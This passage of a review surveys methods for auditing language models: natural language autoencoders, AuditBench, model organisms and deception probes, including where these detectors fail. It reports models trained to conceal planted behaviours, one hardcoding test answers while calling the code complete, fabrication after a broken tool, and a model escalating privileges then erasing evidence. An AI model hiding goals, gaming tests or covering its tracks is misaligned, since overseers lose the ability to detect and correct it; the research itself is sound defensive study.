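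The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If the average error is 0.2 and guessing the mean would give an error of 0.8, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.75. The warm start reached an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

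Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the method unsupervised because its reward contains no question or labelled variable. When a version of Claude answered an English prompt in Russian during one of Anthropic's audits, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned a Russian-speaking user. The researchers doubt they would have thought to ask about this.

### How far a description can be trusted

One test of a description is to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the rabbit couplet described earlier, where the descriptions at the end of the first line included "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into vectors. They then added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation at that point.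 When they scaled this difference up enough, the rhyme changed about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house".

The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector may just have promoted that word. Another experiment avoided this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a vector that made odd answers more common than a random vector did. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that this connects the activation to the choice, but point out that the same edit could work whether the activation represents a belief about the reward, the instructions themselves or a leaning towards certain answers.

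Descriptions also contain many false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more often true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. These findings concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it, but an auditor has no comparable record for checking a claim that the model is planning to deceive someone.

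### Evaluations modelled on audits

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built three tests with answers known to the researchers, in which the description has to give an auditor useful information. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

The latent-knowledge test uses three attributes that may help a model predict text but that it can't reliably report: the age group of a blog's author, the historical period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For each of 32 wordings of the question, Qwen guessed the attribute once from the document and once from descriptions of a few of its own activations on that document. It did better with the descriptions for almost every wording. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the documents alone, so an auditor could probably learn much of the same information by giving the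 text to a stronger model.

The hint test measures how well a description of an activation shows whether a misleading hint caused a model's mistake. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square marking the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square and ran it again. They counted the mistake as caused by the hint if Qwen switched to the correct answer, but not if it gave the same wrong answer. A language model then had to tell these two cases apart using a description of the activation at the last square.

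For the fabrication test, Qwen worked on clerical tasks, such as looking up a record, that a broken tool made impossible. The researchers kept the cases in which it invented the missing information without admitting it. A description passed if it suggested that the information was false, such as by calling it "mock license records". About 1% of transcripts without a fabrication also produced such a description. Scores varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use this test to compare NLAs.

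The tests also show that the best way to read a transcript depends on the variable. Describing the activations at every token takes a lot of compute, so Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations in a window and describing the average. The secret word in taboo models became harder to find as the window grew, because descriptions mentioned it mainly at the start of the reply. Fabrications became easier to find until the window extended beyond the invented text. An auditor who doesn't know what the variable is won't know which window size to use.

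#### Rewarding true claims

Bazzani and Mossing added factuality supervision to reduce false claims. A language model gave each description a score s from 1 to 9 after comparing it with the text and several possible continuations. During training, they added β(s − 5)/4 to the reconstruction reward, choosing β so that the new term accounted for about half of the variation in reward. After 50 training steps with this term, claims about the text were substantially more accurate. The NLA became somewhat worse at reporting concepts that the researchers had added to activations, but the tests showed no other meaningful decline.

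Applying the supervision throughout training was less successful. Given a passage from a Korean language programme's announcement, the ordinary NLA invented details about student clubs in Berkeley and Chicago. The supervised one gave a safer but less informative description, an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation". Supervision also applies only to claims the judge can check. The judge was instructed to ignore claims about the model's inner state, which are the ones an auditor most wants to verify.

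#### Better reconstruction, worse descriptions

All of the scores that Bazzani and Mossing tracked during training rose sharply in the first 100 steps. As training continued to step 500, reconstruction kept improving, but scores fell for historical period and on a test of whether descriptions mention a plausible method for solving a maths problem. These results are averages of twelve runs across four versions of the NLA, so they are unlikely to reflect one unlucky run.

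A likely reason is that a description has limited space. Suppose naming a book's period reduces the reconstruction error by 0.01 and quoting the last few words reduces it by 0.03. If there is room for only one, quoting the words gives a higher reward. An auditor therefore can't choose the best version of an NLA by its FVE alone.

The score for recovering secret words kept improving for most of training, but the score for hint influence stayed flat, and changing the NLA's design didn't affect it either. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have answered without the hint.

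### Descriptions that restate the input

Text inversion occurs when a description restates the text the target model was reading instead of describing how the model interpreted it. The reward encourages this because the target model computes the activation from that text, so a reconstructor with the complete text could in principle repeat the computation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions partially inverted the input, sometimes quoting its sentences. The descriptions couldn't reproduce the whole input because they had fewer than 500 tokens and the inputs were longer. When Bazzani and Mossing gave a verbalizer activations from 12 consecutive tokens instead of one, the longest exact match with the text rose from an average of 2.8 tokens to 11.2. They also trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description. It reached an FVE of 0.64,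 compared with about 0.8 for the full NLA, so a large part of a good reconstruction score can come from recent text.

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a control whose result text inversion can't explain. They gave identical prompts to taboo models with the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow", and the prompts contained none of these words. The verbalizers had been trained only on the original models. Descriptions of the activations at the prompt tokens named the model's own secret word 12 to 25% of the time and another model's word at most 2.8% of the time. Because the text was the same, the difference must have come from the activations.

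Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave the verbalizer the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the same prompt, to separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of the input. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most taboo models. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, so the auditor didn't need a prompt that triggered the behaviour.

This is promising for an auditor who has the model from before the suspicious training, although the change may have been easier to find because the taboo models were fine-tuned so narrowly. On models trained to give harmful advice, the NLAs did better than a method without access to activations but worse than the best existing methods for comparing models.

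### Identifying an activation without ruling out false accounts

Even a description based on the activation may not help an auditor choose between two explanations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026, October draft) distinguishes identification, which is telling which activation a description belongs to, from discrimination, which is telling a true account of an activation from a false account of the same one.

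Denamganaï tested one released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using its reconstructor as a stand-in for a human reader. The reconstructor converts each candidate account into a vector, and the account whose vector is closer to the real activation is selected. This should favour the NLA, because the reconstructor was trained alongside the verbalizer and the selection uses the real activation, which a human reader never sees.

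The identification test compared each activation's own description with descriptions of eight other activations. The activation's own description won all 320 comparisons across 40 conversations. For the discrimination test, another language model rewrote the description to make one claim false, leaving the rest almost unchanged. The original won only 60.2% of these comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. With 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7%, the 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the result is compatible with guessing.

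One description made nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance. Its rival changed "trademark" to "copyright". A one-word edit like this moves the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, but the reconstruction already misses the real activation by about 22 degrees. The movement is also nearly perpendicular to the existing error. If it were exactly perpendicular, the new error would be roughly

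√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

The false claim would then add only about 0.06 degrees, which is also the average increase that Denamganaï measured. Light rewording that kept every claim true added 1.78 degrees, so the reconstructor was more sensitive to wording than to truth.

This could happen because the NLA's reward compares each reconstruction with one activation, without testing whether a false description would have worked equally well. Denamganaï also describes an experiment by Zhang and Turner which suggests that good reconstruction doesn't require sensible claims. They gave an NLA a warm start with implausible claims, and it ended with an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary version. A language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary version.

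Denamganaï's test covers only one checkpoint and only facts that can be checked against the transcript, so it doesn't measure how well an NLA discriminates between claims about plans or intentions. A monitor that reads the transcript might solve the same comparisons easily, but Denamganaï hasn't tested one. The test also assumes that the NLA's original description is true. If the original claim was false, the rival replaced one false claim with another, which would tend to push the score towards 50%.

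### What this means for an unknown variable

A description can suggest a variable that an auditor hadn't considered. For example, an NLA might describe an activation from a policy question as "weighing the effect on Russia". A high reconstruction score gives little reason to prefer that description to "the text mentions Russia" or "the model opposes sanctions", so the suggested variable needs the same checks as one suggested by an SAE feature before the auditor uses it to label data for a probe or DAS.

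*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces *Concept Lens*, a method that proposes candidate phrases and then ranks them by how well their representations match an activation. For example, a model completing a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light should represent "black hole" before answering "event horizon". When the researchers added the correct phrase to the candidates, it ranked in the top ten for 80 to 99% of prompts, depending on the model and the version of the method. When the method had to propose the phrase itself, it did so and ranked it in the top ten for 23 to 62% of prompts.

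The auditor also has to decide which activations to describe. The verbalizers that Torrielli and colleagues tested write about 130 tokens for each activation. On three of their four datasets, between 1% and 30% of tokens had a description relevant to the threat. A simple classifier that used each token's position in the conversation could select 5% of the tokens, and describing only those kept nearly all of the success rate of describing every token. But that classifier learned from descriptions already labelled as relevant or irrelevant to a known threat. Without such labels, an auditor can start with positions that worked for other variables, such as the beginning of the reply, but could still miss a variable that appears elsewhere.

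## Do these methods find hidden goals and unexpected deception?

*AuditBench*, the source of the "Secret Loyalty" example, tests whether an auditor can find a planted behaviour without knowing what it is. Its auditor found the behaviour in about a third of runs just by chatting with the model. Tools for reading activations sometimes raised that rate, but better prompting raised it much more.

### How AuditBench hides a behaviour

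Sheshadri and colleagues combined fourteen behaviours with two ways of implanting them and two ways of training the model not to confess them, which gives 56 models. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only in particular situations. For example, when one model gets a programming problem it can't solve, it writes code that simply returns the answers the tests expect and presents it as a complete solution.

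The first way of implanting a behaviour is to train the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. The second is to train it on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4, the fictional assistant, showed the behaviour. This second method includes no demonstrations, but the model behaves as the documents describe once a system prompt identifies it as PRISM-4.

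After this training, the models often confessed when asked, so the researchers used an automated attacker to extract confessions and a language model to rewrite the replies so that they revealed nothing. They trained half of the models to imitate the rewritten replies through ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained the other half with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), using the rewritten replies as good examples and the original confessions as bad ones. The KTO models confessed less often than the SFT models. Models trained on documents confessed more readily than models trained on conversations.

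The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always write system prompts for the audited model and hold conversations with it, and in most tests it has one extra tool. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool, so each overall success rate is based on 896 runs. A run succeeds if any of the agent's ten guesses describes the planted behaviour.

This rule doesn't penalise wrong guesses, so the success rate doesn't measure how often the agent would report a problem in a harmless model. Llama 3.3 70B may also have had problems before the extra training, and an agent that reports one of them gets no credit.

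### What each tool added

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the model's answer begins, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format, where its training against confession may have less effect. The three best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts. Without the second model, the three techniques scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than chat.

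SAEs and the logit lens, which converts activations into likely next tokens, gave little benefit on any type of model. Honesty steering, which adds to the activations a vector computed from pairs of honest and dishonest responses, did the most harm. The agent compared answers with and without the vector, but steered models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads.

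A steering vector computed from openings that tend to draw out confessions worked better. On document-trained models with SFT, this vector and activation oracles were the strongest activation-based tools, and each beat plain chat on eight of the fourteen behaviours. Both steering vectors are supervised, but neither requires a label for the hidden behaviour. The researcher labels something general, such as honesty or confession, and hopes that changing it will make the model reveal the hidden behaviour.

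The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. On document-trained models with SFT, the five activation-based tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat. They made almost no difference on conversation-trained models with SFT, and they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on KTO models. The hardest group was the conversation-trained models with KTO, where nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat and the best tool added only 2.1 points.

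Text completion had an advantage on document-trained models, reaching 86.6% with SFT and 82.6% with KTO. Those models learned their behaviour from documents, so asking them to continue a document can bring out the text they trained on. A goal that arose during ordinary training might not have been learned from such documents.

### A feature that pointed the agent in the right direction

In one case, an SAE clearly helped. The planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared when the user discussed specific legislation. The agent identified it in 1 of 16 runs on the document-trained SFT model with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool. The tool listed features about AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy and eventually noticed that the model's scepticism was specific to AI.

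This is what an unsupervised search is supposed to do, since nobody gave the agent a variable to look for. But on the same model, the agent also succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two prompting tools. Sheshadri and colleagues had also used this model, along with eleven others, to tune their tools before the main test, so they knew the right answer when they decided how to filter the SAE's output.

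The case is compatible with the weak overall result for SAEs, because a gain of 44 percentage points on one of fourteen behaviours raises the average for that type of model by only about three points.

None of the activation-based tools helped the agent find another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. With a tool that had the model write the user's next message, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained SFT model and 14 on the conversation-trained one. The invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent tested how the model treated people from different companies.

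### From evidence to the right hypothesis

An agent can miss a hidden behaviour even when it has good evidence. On the model that hardcodes test answers, the SAE tool found a feature described as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". Agents responded by asking generic questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the hardcoding.

The description covers the model's input and fits any model that works on programming problems. To find the hidden behaviour from it, the agent would have to think of giving the model an impossible problem and then check whether the code solved it or only passed the tests. The step was smaller for features about AI regulation, because asking the model about the topic was enough to produce the behaviour.

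Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and it isn't limited to SAEs. Petri's summaries of one model described its enthusiasm growing over the course of a conversation, which was the planted behaviour, but agents mistook it for flattery. Agents also neglected useful tools, never using text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without generated prompts.

Some tools also distracted the agent from what it already did well. With chat alone, the agent found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but with Petri's transcripts it found the concern in only 37. Agents that read the summaries asked the model about a third as many questions of their own, and half of those agents used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri. But Petri also raised the number of runs in which the agent detected a model that defers to mistaken users, from 17 to 41.

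These results measure a tool and an agent together. A stronger agent might have made better use of the programming feature, so the weak SAE result doesn't show that the dictionary lacked useful information. During development, the researchers also tested tools separately, by using a language model to judge whether a tool's output was informative about the planted behaviour. But the judge was given the answer, which makes clues much easier to recognise.

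### How the construction of the test model changes the result

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) argues that a good test model should have the planted behaviour, keep the original model's knowledge and conversational ability, and have natural-looking reasoning and activations. Otherwise, an audit may measure damage from the training.

One of their examples is a small model with a secret rule for deciding whether to buy a car. Its original developers had trained it to answer with a single "yes" or "no", which damaged its ability to explain its decisions. When an auditor asks for a reason, it gives none, and the auditor could easily mistake this for concealment.

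Wang and colleagues retrained 80 such models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The models recovered much of their lost knowledge and conversational quality. Where a model recovered more, the logit lens also became better at revealing its rule. In a second collection of 19 models, the logit lens did better on models that had kept more general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76).

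They then planted medical biases in Llama 3.1 8B, such as recommending lower doses to Asian patients. An auditing agent investigated 163 versions of the model, three times each. It began with ten answers that showed the bias, so it had evidence of the behaviour but not of its cause. It could also use SAE features, honesty steering or a lens that converts activations into words.

All three tools helped with the racial bias, but for a bias towards aggressive treatment of young patients, steering lowered the average grade by 0.21 on a scale from 1 to 5. Without these tools, the agent's performance depended largely on whether the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79.

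More realistic models weren't consistently easier or harder to audit. The lens showed more relevant words in race-biased models that had kept more medical accuracy, but fewer in gender-biased models that had kept more conversational quality. Wang and colleagues note that all these relationships are correlations. Something else about the training could affect both realism and detection.

Their preferred way to limit damage is to average the trained weights with the original ones:

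W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_trained

The value of q ranges from 0, which gives the original model, to 1, which gives the fully trained version. In one age-biased model, reducing q to 0.8 brought the model closer to the original on the realism measures, while the bias appeared about as often as before. At 0.6 and below, the bias became too weak for the test.

Mixing ordinary conversations into the training data seems less reliable. Minder and colleagues recommend it to reduce the traces that fine-tuning leaves in activations. In the medical models, which already had almost none of these traces, mixing made the written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's in all six comparisons. The same change can therefore make a test model more realistic for one kind of tool and less realistic for another.

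### Probes for lies that researchers know how to produce

An auditor can name deception in advance, unlike most of these behaviours, and can produce examples by instructing a model to lie about facts it can state correctly. A probe trained on those examples may not detect other lies.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a widely used probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They paired statements of fact with instructions to be honest or deceptive and trained a linear classifier on the activations. They scored each response by averaging the classifier's output over its tokens. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones.

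Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe classifies each response by its average token score. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2%.

#### Does the test model believe it is lying?

Cooney and colleagues at the AI Security Institute in Britain also question the models used as test cases. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Training may have changed its belief, or taught it to produce the sentence without any sense of asserting something false. A probe that detects no lie in such a model may therefore be correct. They examined seven families of openly available test models and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs that lying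 requires. For *AuditBench*, the original researchers had checked the models' behaviour but not the beliefs behind it.

They therefore trained 13 models that reveal the belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One model believes its user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form. When asked whether it knows the user's gender, it writes in its reasoning that it does but should deny it, and then answers that it does not.

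The table compares three detectors on these models and on the same underlying models when prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged. Random guessing gives 0.5 on both balanced accuracy and AUROC.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
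| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe read after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Goldowsky-Dill probe still scores a lie the model was trained to tell higher than an honest answer about three-quarters of the time, but its threshold no longer separates the two. A researcher could move the threshold using labelled examples of the new lies, but an auditor who doesn't know what the lies look like has no such examples.

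The two probes seem to fail for different reasons. The Goldowsky-Dill probe was already near chance when Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to produce the secret about gender, so it had trouble with this type of lie even without fine-tuning. The follow-up-question probe scored 0.85 on the prompted secret, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its later decline.

A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained models, at 0.82. The comparison favours this method, because the researchers had discarded the trained models' responses when the reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. More generally, researchers have to detect a lie in some other way before they can prove that a test model is lying, so their tests leave out lies that nobody can detect.

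### What the probes may be detecting instead

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the shortcuts that such probes learn. They asked models to play characters who reject established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist who thinks that the Moon landing was a hoax. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. This definition deliberately includes role-play, because a user would still read the same falsehood.

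Most probes did well when true answers came from the ordinary assistant and false ones from the character, but a probe can succeed in that test by recognising the system prompt. When both answers were given under the character's prompt, the AUROC of the Goldowsky-Dill probe on Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.86 to 0.44, and that of the follow-up probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33. Some other probes barely changed in score, including one trained on truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompts, which stayed at about 0.90.

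Another test separated truthfulness from following instructions. The model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The test compared a true answer that broke the formatting rule, "(13)", with a false answer that followed it, "[11]". Nearly every earlier probe rated the false answer as more truthful. The one exception gave inverted scores in several of the other tests.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports a related shortcut. Its probes detected that the model had been instructed to deceive, even when its answer was correct. Such a probe could still be used to flag those instructions, but a model with a hidden goal may not have received any, so the probe might have nothing to detect.

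Better training data can remove a shortcut that researchers have identified. Von Klinski and colleagues added training questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, and labelled the answers by whether they were true. Their new probe scored 0.98 when both answers were given under the same character's prompt, and 1.00 on the obedience test. The 0.98 is more informative, because they had designed the training data so that the probe would pass the obedience test.

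The researchers don't claim to have found every shortcut. On Gemma 4, the follow-up probe did almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but scored 0.17 when true and false answers shared a character's prompt. It had relied on some other shortcut, which the researchers haven't identified. So even a supervised search for a known variable can depend on finding a second, unknown one.

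### Do SAE features help with deception?

An SAE might separate lying from such shortcuts by giving each its own feature. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested whether this makes probes transfer better. It used four datasets from Liars' Bench, which contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models (*The Geometry of Lies*, 2026).

They trained one probe on the activations of Gemma 2 27B and another on the strengths of 131,072 SAE features at the same layer. They trained both on 1,000 examples in a separate dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. For comparison, the last two columns of the table give results for probes trained on half of each test dataset and tested on the other half. These probes use activations taken after a follow-up question about deception. All figures are AUROC.

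| Type of lie | Activations | SAE features | Activations, same dataset | SAE features, same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading the user of something false about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous task | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

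The SAE features kept nearly all the information that the same-dataset probes could use, so the dictionary still captured the difference between lies and honest answers. But using these features didn't make the learned distinction transfer to new types of lie. Most of the problem seems to come from the training examples, which both methods shared.

In the last row, both probes scored below chance. The effect was larger on another model, Mistral Small, where the ordinary probe scored 0.14 at one layer and 0.13 at another, which means it ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies about 86% of the time. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents the two types of lie in opposite ways. A simpler possibility is that the probe had learned to detect disobedience. Safety training encourages a model to deny knowledge of hazardous tasks, so a lie denying that knowledge would look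 obedient to the probe. Labeling errors may also contribute, since Cooney and colleagues found some in the benchmark's harmful contexts.

Reversing the probe's scores would make it a good detector of this lie, but the auditor would need labelled examples to know to reverse them. The comparison also covers only one SAE layer, and the researchers ran no significance tests.

Both sets of probes were supervised, so this experiment tested SAE features as inputs to a classifier. It didn't test whether an auditor who read the feature descriptions would notice an unfamiliar type of lie. *AuditBench* comes closer to testing this, because several of its behaviours involve misleading the user, but its SAE tool helped little either.

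### What developers report finding

Outside these tests, the evidence comes mostly from companies' audits of their own models. Bazzani and Mossing summarise two cases that Anthropic, where Mossing works, reported in 2026. While training Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used NLAs to find instances where the model seemed to reason about a grader. Neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading, so reading the transcript would probably not have revealed this.

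In the second case, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised a way to gain extra privileges on a computer system and then removed the evidence. NLA descriptions described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection and parts of the exploit as deliberately made to look innocent. The actions were already suspicious, and the descriptions added a motive. Claims about motives are the hardest to check because nothing in the transcript can confirm them.

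Both cases are self-reported successes, and the summary gives no count of misses or false alarms. Suppose a developer examines 100,000 transcripts and the model thinks about a grader in 100 of them. If NLA descriptions mention a grader in 60% of those 100 transcripts and in 1% of the others, the developer gets 60 true findings and about 1,000 false ones. Readers of a report that described only two of the true findings couldn't tell that most of the findings were false.

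Dictionaries have also produced findings in models with no planted behaviour. Wu and Che applied their comparison with reference models to Qwen 2.5. The second SAE, trained on what the reference models couldn't explain, had features that were active on text justifying emergency powers, suspending media during unrest, and limiting individual rights for the sake of order. Changing these features shifted how often the model refused political requests and how often it framed them in terms of law and order, but didn't change its answers to 100 unrelated prompts.

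This is closer to open-ended discovery, and the intervention connects the features to the model's answers. However, Wu and Che describe it as an uncontrolled finding that depends on their choice of reference models and prompts. The finding shows how Qwen differs from four other models, which is weaker than showing that Qwen has a hidden political goal. Nobody knows all of Qwen's unusual tendencies, so we can't tell what share of them the method found.

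### The missing comparison

Planted behaviours solve that problem because the researchers know what there is to find. But these behaviours are unusually narrow, and narrow fine-tuning can leave the obvious traces that Minder and colleagues found. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours would help with naturally occurring ones.

Researchers who know the answer can also influence the test, because they choose the prompts from which a tool gathers features, tune its filters and write the rules for grading guesses. In *AuditBench*, six of the fourteen behaviours were used during tool development. Separate results for the other eight would be a fairer measure of how the tools perform on unfamiliar behaviours.

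Few experiments compare supervised and unsupervised methods on the same unknown target. *AuditBench* includes two supervised steering vectors alongside SAEs and activation oracles, but no collection of probes. Moustafa and colleagues compare activations with SAE features, but supply the label "deceptive" to both. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which several activation-based methods, including NLAs, did no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, which is an easier task than deciding what to look for.

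In a direct comparison, one auditor would have a set of probes prepared before the behaviour was chosen, another would have an SAE and a third an NLA. All three would have the same time and the same ability to prompt the model. Some of the models would contain no planted behaviour, so that false accusations would count too. Sheshadri and colleagues describe two earlier exercises with human auditors that partly match this design. In one, three of four teams found a hidden objective. In the other, auditors who could only prompt the models couldn't identify those that were deliberately underperforming. Human auditors can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, but an AI agent can, because each new run starts without that knowledge.
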